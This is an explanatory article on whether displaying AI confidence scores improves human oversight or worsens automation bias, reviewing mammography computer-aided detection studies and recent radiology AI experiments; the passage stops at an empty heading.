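# Does displaying an AI's confidence improve human oversight or deepen automation bias?

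## What is automation bias, and what does a confidence score tell an overseer?

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. It also includes the tendency to assume that nothing is wrong when an alarm or detector gives no warning. Early research dealt mostly with aircraft cockpits, where pilots had begun to leave monitoring to their instruments, and later research covered control rooms and hospitals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks by international experts, finds the same bias in people who use newer AI tools, including tools for medical diagnosis.

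An overseer here is a person who must accept, correct or reject an AI system's output, such as a radiologist who reads scans with the help of software or a programmer who reviews AI-written code. Many systems give the overseer a confidence score, a number or label indicating how likely the output is to be correct. Designers add these scores so that people can judge each suggestion separately instead of trusting or distrusting the whole system, as Li and Steyvers (2026) explain in *Learning to Trust*. Experiments have tested whether people use the scores that way, but they are hard to follow without some vocabulary.

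### Commission, omission and complacency

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a writer using a spell-checker can make an error of commission by accepting a wrong correction to an unusual surname, or an error of omission by overlooking "form" typed for "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it.

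Radiology is the main test case for both errors. Doctors there have worked for decades with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that places symbols on a medical image to mark suspicious areas. Medical papers often call these marks prompts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists the size, shape and number of the marks among the factors that can change how well a doctor reads images with the software. A radiologist makes an error of commission by ordering a biopsy of harmless tissue because the software marked it, and an error of omission by passing over an unmarked tumour that they would have found without the software.

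A companion FDA guidance separates detection aids, which only direct attention to a place, from diagnostic aids, which can add a score for the probability that each lesion is malignant. Such a score can affect commission errors, because the doctor can weigh a mark scored 30% differently from one scored 95%. It doesn't help with omissions if the unmarked parts of the image have no score. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) used a display that also scored unflagged findings, in an experiment with veterinary radiologists. The screen listed 33 possible findings for every X-ray with an "AI confidence" beside each, and a red triangle flagged those at 60% or above. A radiologist could therefore see that an unflagged finding stood at 50%, which a plain mark would not have shown.

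Commission errors are fairly easy to count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in computational pathology, describes a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in a 2012 review. The measure counts how often a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer, which leaves out mistakes the person would have made anyway. Omission errors are harder to count, because someone who never looked at an unmarked part of an image made no first judgment about it. To find those errors, researchers usually have to compare readings made with and without the aid.

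Complacency, a related idea, means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Spot-checking one output in a thousand is sensible if the system almost never fails, but careless if it fails every tenth time. Complacency is about how much a person checks, while automation bias is about what they decide. A complacent overseer may make no mistakes if the system happens to be right, and a careful one may examine the evidence closely and still defer to the machine.

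Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency, they found, appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which occurs in teams as well as individuals. Having several tasks probably does not fully explain the bias, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that it also occurs in people with only one task, possibly because checking the automated output is itself complex.

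### Over-reliance, under-reliance and trust

The errors of an overseer who reviews finished outputs fit in a small table.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explicitly distinguishes over-reliance, which is an action, from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone short of time may rely on a system they distrust. Someone else may report high trust in a system mainly because it tends to agree with them, a case that Raees and Papangelis (2026) raise in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

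An average trust rating therefore measures neither error, and neither does the rate of agreement with the AI. Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right. One overseer accepts exactly those 80 and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 80 roughly at random, about 64 of them right and 16 wrong. Both agreed with the AI 80% of the time, and both might rate it four stars out of five, but the second accepted 16 of the 20 errors and rejected 16 right answers. A design change that raises trust makes people more likely to accept both right and wrong outputs (the left-hand column of the table), so it can reduce under-reliance while increasing over-reliance.

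Only the first overseer achieves complementarity, which means that a human and an AI together do better than either alone. This assumes that the overseer would not have got all 100 right without help. A person who accepts everything can only match the AI's accuracy.

Studies differ in which cases they count as over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a person relied on the AI if they had already reached the same answer. Raees and Papangelis show that when the person and the AI both start out wrong and the wrong answer stands, the older method counts this as over-reliance. A stricter method from Schemmer and colleagues excludes it, because the person may have made the same mistake independently. Over-reliance rates from two experiments may therefore not be comparable.

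### Advice before or after the person's own judgment

The stricter count requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer, and whether that record exists depends on the order of work. In an advice-first order, the person sees the AI's output from the start, while in a human-first order, they record a provisional judgment before seeing the output and may then revise it. Researchers also call these orders one-step and two-step, or concurrent and sequential, and radiologists call them concurrent reading and second reading.

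The usual worry about showing people the AI's advice before they make their own judgment is anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the information that arrives first. Fogliato and colleagues tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record their own judgment first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The order alone can therefore change how often people agree with the AI without making them better at telling when it is right.

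The order also affects what we can learn from experiments. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide before seeing the AI's advice and 4 showed the advice first (some did both), largely because the measures require an initial decision. A workplace that shows the AI's answer from the start is therefore using the less-studied order.

### Where confidence scores come from

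An "87%" on a screen looks the same whatever produced it. Several quite different procedures could have.

The oldest source of confidence scores is the classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories and computes a number between 0 and 1 for each category. The veterinary tool was a classifier whose score was the average output of eight neural networks. Such a score looks like a probability but may not match real frequencies, and Fogliato and colleagues warned their participants of this.

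Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a rough equivalent. They generate text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and compute a probability for each. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) explains that training teaches the model to predict the next token, not to estimate whether a finished answer is correct. The raw probabilities are therefore often unreliable as confidence scores, and they tend to bunch near the top of the scale.

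Another kind of score measures agreement among repeated samples. The developer runs the same question several times and takes the share of runs that end in the most common answer, so eight matching answers out of ten give a score of 80%. As *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains, the method assumes that a confident model should give stable answers. But a model can make the same mistake in all ten runs, which gives a wrong answer a score of 100%. The method also takes more computation, since every extra sample is another full run.

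The easiest way to obtain a model's confidence is to prompt the model to state it, either as a percentage or in words such as "I'm fairly sure". How informative these statements are varies greatly by model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models asked simply for a percentage give a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answer is right. Stated confidence is more informative in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) found in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* that the stated confidence of three such models predicted correctness better than agreement between two sampled answers did, and that combining the two signals worked better than using either alone.

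### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two separate ways, and most of the confusion about displayed confidence comes from running them together.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it scores at 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Papers report this as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating calibration as a matter of whether the stated value matches actual accuracy, not whether the scores put cases in a useful order.

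An AI that is right 90% of the time and attaches "90%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an overseer choose which answers to check. If 100 of its 1,000 answers are wrong and the overseer has time to check only 100, they have to pick blindly and will find about 10 of the errors, the same as they would without scores. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes this point with a constant score of 0.6, and adds that a chatbot that hedges every sentence equally has the same defect.

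Another AI with the same overall accuracy might attach 99% confidence to 800 of its answers and 54% to the other 200. It is also perfectly calibrated, so it makes 8 errors in the 99% group and 92 in the 54% group. An overseer who uses the same 100 checks on the 54% group will find about 46 errors instead of 10.

Scores can also have perfect discrimination and terrible calibration, as they would if every right answer scored 99% and every wrong one 97%. A person who sees 97% will probably accept the answer without checking it, but software that sorted the answers by score would put all the errors at the bottom of the list. This matters for confidence-based routing, which uses the AI's confidence to decide which cases a person judges, whether or not the person sees the score. Routing depends mainly on the order of the scores. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) evaluates it by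 measures including the share of cases that the system clears automatically, the share of would-be errors that it sends to review, and the share of wrong decisions that go uncaught.

Medical papers use "discrimination" a little differently. It usually means separating people who have or will develop a condition from those who will not, as in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026). The score is then the probability of disease rather than confidence in the prediction, so a 2% probability of cancer is a low score even though it amounts to a high-confidence prediction of "no cancer".

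The same papers describe an aid by its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it correctly flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears. Neither is a confidence score, though both are easy to mistake for one. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening, 10 have cancer, and the aid has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 9 of the 10 cancers and also 99 of the 990 healthy women, so about one flag in twelve is correct. One of the 892 women it did not flag has cancer, and a doctor who assumes that all of them are healthy will miss it.

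### Two predictions

One prediction is that displaying an AI's confidence directs the overseer's attention to likely errors. The overseer would check low-scoring outputs more carefully and catch mistakes they would otherwise have missed, so over-reliance would fall without a matching rise in under-reliance. For this to work, scores have to be generally lower when the AI is wrong, and the overseer has to act on them.

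The rival prediction is that a confidence score makes overseers more likely to accept wrong answers. According to Li and Steyvers, people already believe that higher confidence means higher accuracy when they first see these displays, and an AI whose scores ran too high misled their participants at first. On this view, a wrong answer marked 95% is more dangerous than the same answer with no score, because the overseer takes the score as a reason to stop checking and so over-relies on the AI.

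## How did computer-aided detection make some radiologists less accurate?

In 1998 the FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). By 2008, US radiologists were using CAD on about three-quarters of screening mammograms. Meanwhile, researchers were finding that some radiologists did worse with it. Some recalled more healthy women for further tests because the software had marked areas without cancer, and some missed cancers it had not marked.

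### Read first, then look at the marks

According to the FDA (1998), routine screening in the US missed about 20 cancers for every 80 it found. In roughly half of the missed cases, the radiologist had overlooked the signs of cancer, and in the other half the signs looked benign. The ImageChecker was meant to help radiologists notice the signs they would otherwise overlook. It scanned each film with a laser, searched the digital image for possible signs of cancer, and displayed it on a monitor with markers over the suspicious areas.

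The approval required radiologists to read the film in the usual way before switching on the CAD markers, then go back and check the marked places. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes the device as a way to reduce "observational oversights" after the initial reading. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of screening technology, adds that radiologists must not discard a finding of their own because the software left it unmarked. If radiologists follow both rules, CAD can only add to the cancers they find on their own.

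Nearly all the software's marks were false positives. It put about two on each woman's set of four images, but only about 5 in every 1,000 screened women had cancer, so radiologists had to dismiss roughly 2,000 marks per 1,000 women. In an early clinical study by Freer and Ulissey, which *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* summarises, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

Early results were encouraging. The manufacturer's studies suggested that radiologists would find almost 88 of every 100 cancers with CAD, instead of 80. Freer and Ulissey reported 19.5% more cancers with CAD, while the recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), radiologists found 105 cancers on their own and another 8 after looking at CAD's marks.

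In both of these clinical studies, radiologists recorded a verdict without CAD and then immediately looked at its marks. This design measures the detections that the marks add, but it can hardly reveal cancers that radiologists miss because they rely on CAD. In the 2006 study, the software failed to mark 27 of the 113 cancers, but the radiologists had already recorded all 27 before seeing any marks. The study doesn't show whether they would have found those cancers in a busy clinic, where they might glance at the marks early or read less carefully because they expect a second check.

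Clinics adopted CAD quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for it in 2002, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001 and on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms by 2008.

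### More recalls and biopsies

In 2007 researchers working with the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries, published a large study of CAD in ordinary US practice. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced the ImageChecker during those years, so the researchers could compare the same facilities before and after.

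| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by 19.7%, but the number of cancers found barely changed. The increase in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Across all 43 facilities, the area under the curve, which estimates how well radiologists separated mammograms with cancer from those without, was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it, after adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities.

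In a before-and-after comparison, some other change can look like an effect of the software. The 36 facilities that never adopted CAD partly guard against this. The seven adopters started with slightly higher specificity than the others (90.2% against 89.2%), so a small fall towards the average would have been unsurprising, but they ended up two points below it. Their patients and radiologists had changed little, and the effect remained after excluding each facility's first three months of CAD use, when people were still learning.

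The findings on recalls are therefore fairly solid, but those on sensitivity are not. Only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD, so the study could easily have failed to detect a real gain of 3.6 points. The researchers estimated that a conclusive study would need about 750,000 mammograms. Assuming the gain was real, they calculated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. That cancer might well have been ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that often grows slowly. The software was good at marking calcifications, the small mineral deposits that often accompany this form, and ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 28% to 37% of all cancers found.

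A later study by some of the same researchers found a much smaller drop in specificity. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the study covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. At the centres that introduced it, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Sensitivity did not change. The three-point drop at the seven facilities in the earlier study was probably not typical, although specificity fell in both studies.

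Laboratory studies help show why recalls went up. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were found only after a negative screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of these mammograms, up from 32.2% without it. They also recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases, up from 16.9%, and all 19 recalled more women. CAD's marks made the radiologists more suspicious in general, which helped them find some cancers but also produced false alarms.

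Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, traced this effect to single spots on the film. They used paper forms from a British trial, where readers had noted each suspicious area and rated it from 1 to 5. Readers were 4.9 percentage points more likely to rate a harmless spot as suspicious when they saw a false computer mark on it than when they read the same film without marks. A correct mark made them only 2.8 points more likely to rate a real cancer as suspicious. These mammograms were all from women with cancer, so the results don't directly measure how often healthy women would be recalled, but they do show that the marks changed readers' opinions of individual spots.

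### Cancers without a mark

Researchers noticed the missing marks almost by accident. In the British trial, run by Taylor and colleagues, 50 readers (30 radiologists and 20 other trained staff) interpreted 180 cases twice, once with the ImageChecker's marks and once without. On average, CAD made no significant difference. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues wanted to estimate how often people go wrong when the software does, but the trial contained too few software failures. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), they therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had correctly marked only 10 of the cancers. It had put marks only in the wrong places on 11 and no marks on the other 9.

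Twenty readers from the original trial read these cases with CAD and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% with CAD in the trial. Either the software had misled them or the cases were very hard. To find out which, the researchers gave the same films without CAD marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

| Share of cancers recalled | With CAD (20 readers) | Without CAD (19 other readers) |
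|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 21% | 46% |

The cases were hard. Six experienced readers later examined the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and their answers suggested that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it. Readers with CAD recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

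The bigger weakness is that the two columns come from different people. The second group was an afterthought, so readers couldn't be assigned at random. The CAD group had more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19), which should have helped it if anything. But it also did worse on the correctly marked cancers and cleared slightly more of the healthy women (90% against 86%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest that these 20 people may simply have been less inclined to recall anyone. That could explain part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, because the gap on correctly marked cancers was only 9 points.

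An American experiment by Taplin and colleagues avoids the problem, because the same 19 radiologists read the films with and without CAD, six months apart. Patient Care reported the results in *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*. Among cancers diagnosed within a year, the radiologists found 82.7% of those the software marked when they read without CAD and 83.1% when they read with it. For cancers the software didn't mark, the figure fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. Overall sensitivity hardly changed (63.2% without CAD and 62% with it), so the average alone would not have revealed this drop. Taplin suggested that the radiologists may have been deferring to the software over their own interpretation.

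The drop in Taplin's experiment was 7 points, far less than the 25 in the British one. The British readers' expectations may partly explain the difference. In the earlier trial they had used a tool that marked roughly two-thirds of the cancers. The new set looked similar, and nobody warned them that the software would now miss two-thirds. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the usual share of cancers, and five thought its marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

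Radiologists who relax a little over unmarked films are responding to a real pattern, not just being careless. When software marks most films, the absence of marks can be more informative than their presence. Suppose a clinic screens 2,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer. The software marks 9 of the 10 cancers, in line with an early evaluation of the ImageChecker, and leaves 27% of the healthy women's films unmarked, as it did in the British test set. About 1,460 women then have at least one mark, and 9 of them, or 1 in 162, have cancer. About 540 have no marks, and 1 of them has cancer. The average risk is 1 in 200, so a mark barely changes the estimated risk, while the absence of marks lowers it to about 1 in 540.

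In the British test set, the same habit was dangerous, since 9 of the 27 unmarked cases had cancer. For the same reason, we can't assume that overall sensitivity in real clinics would fall by 25 points. If the software leaves one cancer in ten unmarked, a 25-point drop on those cancers lowers overall sensitivity by 2.5 points. The 2007 study was much too small to detect a loss of that size, and correct marks on other cases could have offset it.

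It is less clear what readers are thinking when this happens. A reader might stop searching an unmarked film too early and never see the tumour. Or they might see an ambiguous spot, notice that the software had not marked it, and conclude that it is harmless. Alberdi and colleagues thought both probably happened. In the second case, readers would be using a detection aid for diagnosis, contrary to its purpose, and searching more carefully would not prevent the error.

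The 2008 analysis of the trial forms fits either explanation. Using CAD made readers 4.7 percentage points less likely to note a cancerous area that CAD had not correctly marked, and 3.7 points less likely to rate it as suspicious. When CAD had correctly marked the area, readers were 1.6 points more likely to note it and 2.0 points more likely to rate it as suspicious. Readers wrote down only what they thought needed attention, so a blank on the form could mean that they had missed an area or had seen it and dismissed it.

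### Stronger readers lost more

Marks also affected different readers differently. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, re-analysed the decisions on the 60 cancers in the original British trial, looking for effects that the average had hidden. For each cancer, they defined difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. For each reader, they calculated

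discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

also from the readings without CAD. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 on this measure, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

They then used regression to estimate how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without CAD. The difference between the two estimates is the effect of the CAD marks for that combination of ability and difficulty. The pattern of effects suggested dividing the readers at an ability of 0.65, with 6 strong readers in one group and 44 in the other, and dividing the cancers into 45 easier ones and 15 harder ones that at least half of the readers had missed.

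With CAD, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the 6 strongest recalled 14.5 points fewer of the harder ones. These effects had cancelled out in the original analysis, so the readers had seemed to be ignoring the CAD marks.

The loss among strong readers makes sense given which cancers the software missed. It had correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that were easier for readers to detect, but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. A strong reader who might have found one of these harder cancers would usually see no mark to support the suspicion. Povyakalo and colleagues report that the device was labeled as not increasing the potential for missed lesions when used as directed, but their results suggest that it did for at least some people.

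The six strong readers' drop in recall of harder cancers with CAD is the most striking finding in the mammography research, but also one of the shakiest. They recalled 40% of these cancers without CAD, compared with 29% for everyone else, and about 26% with it. They made only 89 recorded decisions on these cancers without CAD, so the drop of 14.5 points amounts to about 13 decisions. The researchers also chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. And because ability scores came from the readings without CAD, some of the six may have qualified partly through luck that would not carry over to the session with CAD. Regression to the mean could account for much of the drop.

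The researchers considered and rejected this explanation because a reader's ability score was only weakly related to their sensitivity. A better answer comes from the 2008 analysis, in which Alberdi and colleagues measured ability across both sessions to avoid the bias. The strongest 10 to 20% of readers still did worse with CAD on moderately difficult cancer areas, even though this part of the analysis covered only areas the software had marked correctly. The researchers suggested that false marks may distract good readers or lead them to discount marks in general. The harm to strong readers is therefore plausible, but its size is very uncertain, and it may not come only from missing marks.

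### The same radiologists in everyday practice

Radiologists may behave differently with test sets than with real patients. Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms taken at US clinics from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists who read them used CAD for about four-fifths of them. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could have been due to chance. Specificity was nearly identical (91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without), and so was the number of cancers found, at 4.1 per 1,000 mammograms. Lehman and colleagues found neither the surge in recalls seen in the 2007 study nor any benefit from CAD.

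Of the radiologists, 107 had read some mammograms with CAD and some without, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, ethnicity and time since the last mammogram, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53).

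This comparison rules out the possibility that weaker radiologists happened to work at the clinics with CAD, but not differences between the patients. Many of these radiologists worked at some sites with the software and others without, and clinics may have used CAD on the more difficult mammograms. Only 45,990 readings were done without CAD, which at the study's overall cancer rate would include around 230 cancers. The plausible range for the odds ratio was 0.29 to 0.97, which only just excludes 1, the value for no effect. The researchers called for caution because this was a subgroup analysis. They noted that the result agrees with Taplin's finding on unmarked cancers, although their records did not show which cancers the software had marked.

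Lehman and colleagues saw no reason for US insurers and patients to keep paying extra for CAD, which was costing them more than $400 million a year.

### One reader with CAD against two without

The best result for CAD comes from England, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008) tested whether one reader with CAD could do as well as two readers without it. The trial randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Nearly all of the women therefore had their mammograms read both ways, and the main comparison was between the two methods on the same films.

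Among the 28,204 women in that group, the two methods together found 227 cancers. Double reading found 199 of them and a single reader with CAD found 198. Of the 227, 170 were found by both methods, 29 only by double reading, and 28 only by single reading with CAD. The recall rate was 3.4% for double reading and 3.9% for single reading with CAD, a significant difference that comes to about 140 extra recalls.

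This result seems inconsistent with the idea that CAD generally makes readers less accurate. Two readers usually find more cancers than one, so if one reader with CAD matches two, the software was probably helping on balance. But the trial had no group in which a single reader worked without CAD, so it could not measure that help directly. The percentages are also based on 227 cancers that exclude any missed by both methods, such as a tumour that the software did not mark and every reader overlooked.

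The trial and the US studies therefore measured different things, and they may both be right. Correct marks could have helped readers catch more cancers than missing marks led them to overlook. Practice may also matter. The readers in the earlier British trial each read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, whereas about half of the readings with CAD in the 2007 US study came from radiologists who had read 2,000 or fewer in the previous year. More experienced readers may be better at dismissing false marks, though no one has tested this explanation directly.

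### Marks without a stated confidence

A developer can reduce needless recalls from false marks by making the software mark fewer places, but then more cancers will go unmarked. If the software marks more places, fewer cancers will go unmarked, but radiologists will have more false marks to dismiss and will find an unmarked film even more reassuring.

A confidence score on each mark might ease this trade-off. The ImageChecker's marks showed whether the software had detected a calcification or a mass, but in most of these studies the screen did not show how likely a mark was to be right. Exceptions include *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, which used marks of varying size, and a Dutch system that gave scores on request, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. The large US studies and the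 British trials compared reading with marks to reading without them, or to a second reader. None of them compared marks with scores to marks without scores, so they do not show whether a score would have prevented the extra recalls or made radiologists look harder at an unmarked tumour.

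## Do current AI aids still lead radiologists into error?

Current AI aids help radiologists more than the older software did, but radiologists still tend to follow the AI when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a Swedish randomised trial in which AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of breast cancers, against 73.8% for standard double reading. Overall detection rates like these are little help in understanding the few cases where the AI is wrong. To study those, researchers either collect cases that a real system got wrong or make up wrong advice.

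### Wrong grades for mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The system suggested the correct category for the first 10 mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

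| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were about equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded only 2 or 3 of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the most experienced graded 5 or 6. Inexperienced radiologists were also much more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that exaggerated how suspicious a mammogram was.

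The fall from about 80% to 20% overstates how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because it compares mammograms where the AI was right with mammograms where it was wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no readings without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of mammograms correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20.

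The set-up also encouraged people to defer to the AI. The AI was simulated, and it gained credibility by making ten correct suggestions in a row before the errors began. As Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that an AI's errors can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

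AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in Milan that used subtler errors. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms after researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed a wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they made their own reading first, they still switched to the wrong answer in 61 of 180 (34%). Deciding first gave them little protection, although it had made people less likely to agree with the AI in the veterinary experiment by Fogliato and colleagues.

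Both rates fell by about half when the radiologists also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image most influenced the AI. But the heatmaps came in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Pesapane, who led the study, also warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing.

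### Cancers that the AI calls normal

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, included the comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half showed lung cancer, and the radiologists said for each X-ray whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In the first session they worked alone. In the other three, every X-ray came with a "Normal" or "Abnormal" result that they believed an AI program had produced. One of the researchers had actually chosen the results, 78 of them right and 12 wrong. The errors were 4 cancers labeled normal and 8 healthy patients labeled abnormal.

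The researchers also told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. In the last session, they again said the results would stay on file, and a box outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray that the AI classified as abnormal. The analysis covers five radiologists because the sixth did not fully believe the cover story.

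| On the X-rays with wrong AI results | No AI | Kept on file | Deleted | Kept on file, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Healthy patients sent for a scan | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Working alone, the radiologists almost never missed these four cancers, so the AI's wrong results probably caused nearly all of the later misses. Each figure for missed cancers comes from only 20 decisions, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the increase was statistically significant in all three AI sessions. When the AI was right, the radiologists did better than they had alone.

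Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, even though X-rays labelled normal had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the abnormal X-rays and left radiologists more energy to search the others. The box session always came last, so greater familiarity with the X-rays could also explain the result.

Real software has produced a similar drop. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to interpret 60 mammography cases, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system had failed to mark 14 cancers, and the readers' median sensitivity on those fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. That 32-point drop is larger than the 25-point gap Alberdi and colleagues found for unmarked cancers in 2004, and this time the same people read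 the cases both ways.

As in the 2004 experiment, part of the drop may have occurred only because the readers with AI were less inclined to recall anyone. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy cases that the AI had falsely marked. The researchers interpret the results differently, suggesting that readers can dismiss false marks but are misled when marks are missing.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the unmarked cancers, readers fixated on points in the image 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that each fixation was also slightly shorter on these cases, but the researchers' earlier conference abstract reports the shorter fixations on the falsely marked cases instead. Pesapane interprets the eye-tracking data as evidence that readers searched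 less. But the changes are tiny compared with the loss of sensitivity, and these averages do not show whether readers overlooked a tumour or saw it and dismissed it.

AI can also direct radiologists' attention to lesions. Hall (2025) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a different commercial system. With AI, they looked longer at the areas containing lesions, and their area under the curve was 4% higher. Reading time, sensitivity and specificity did not differ.

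### False alarms and experience

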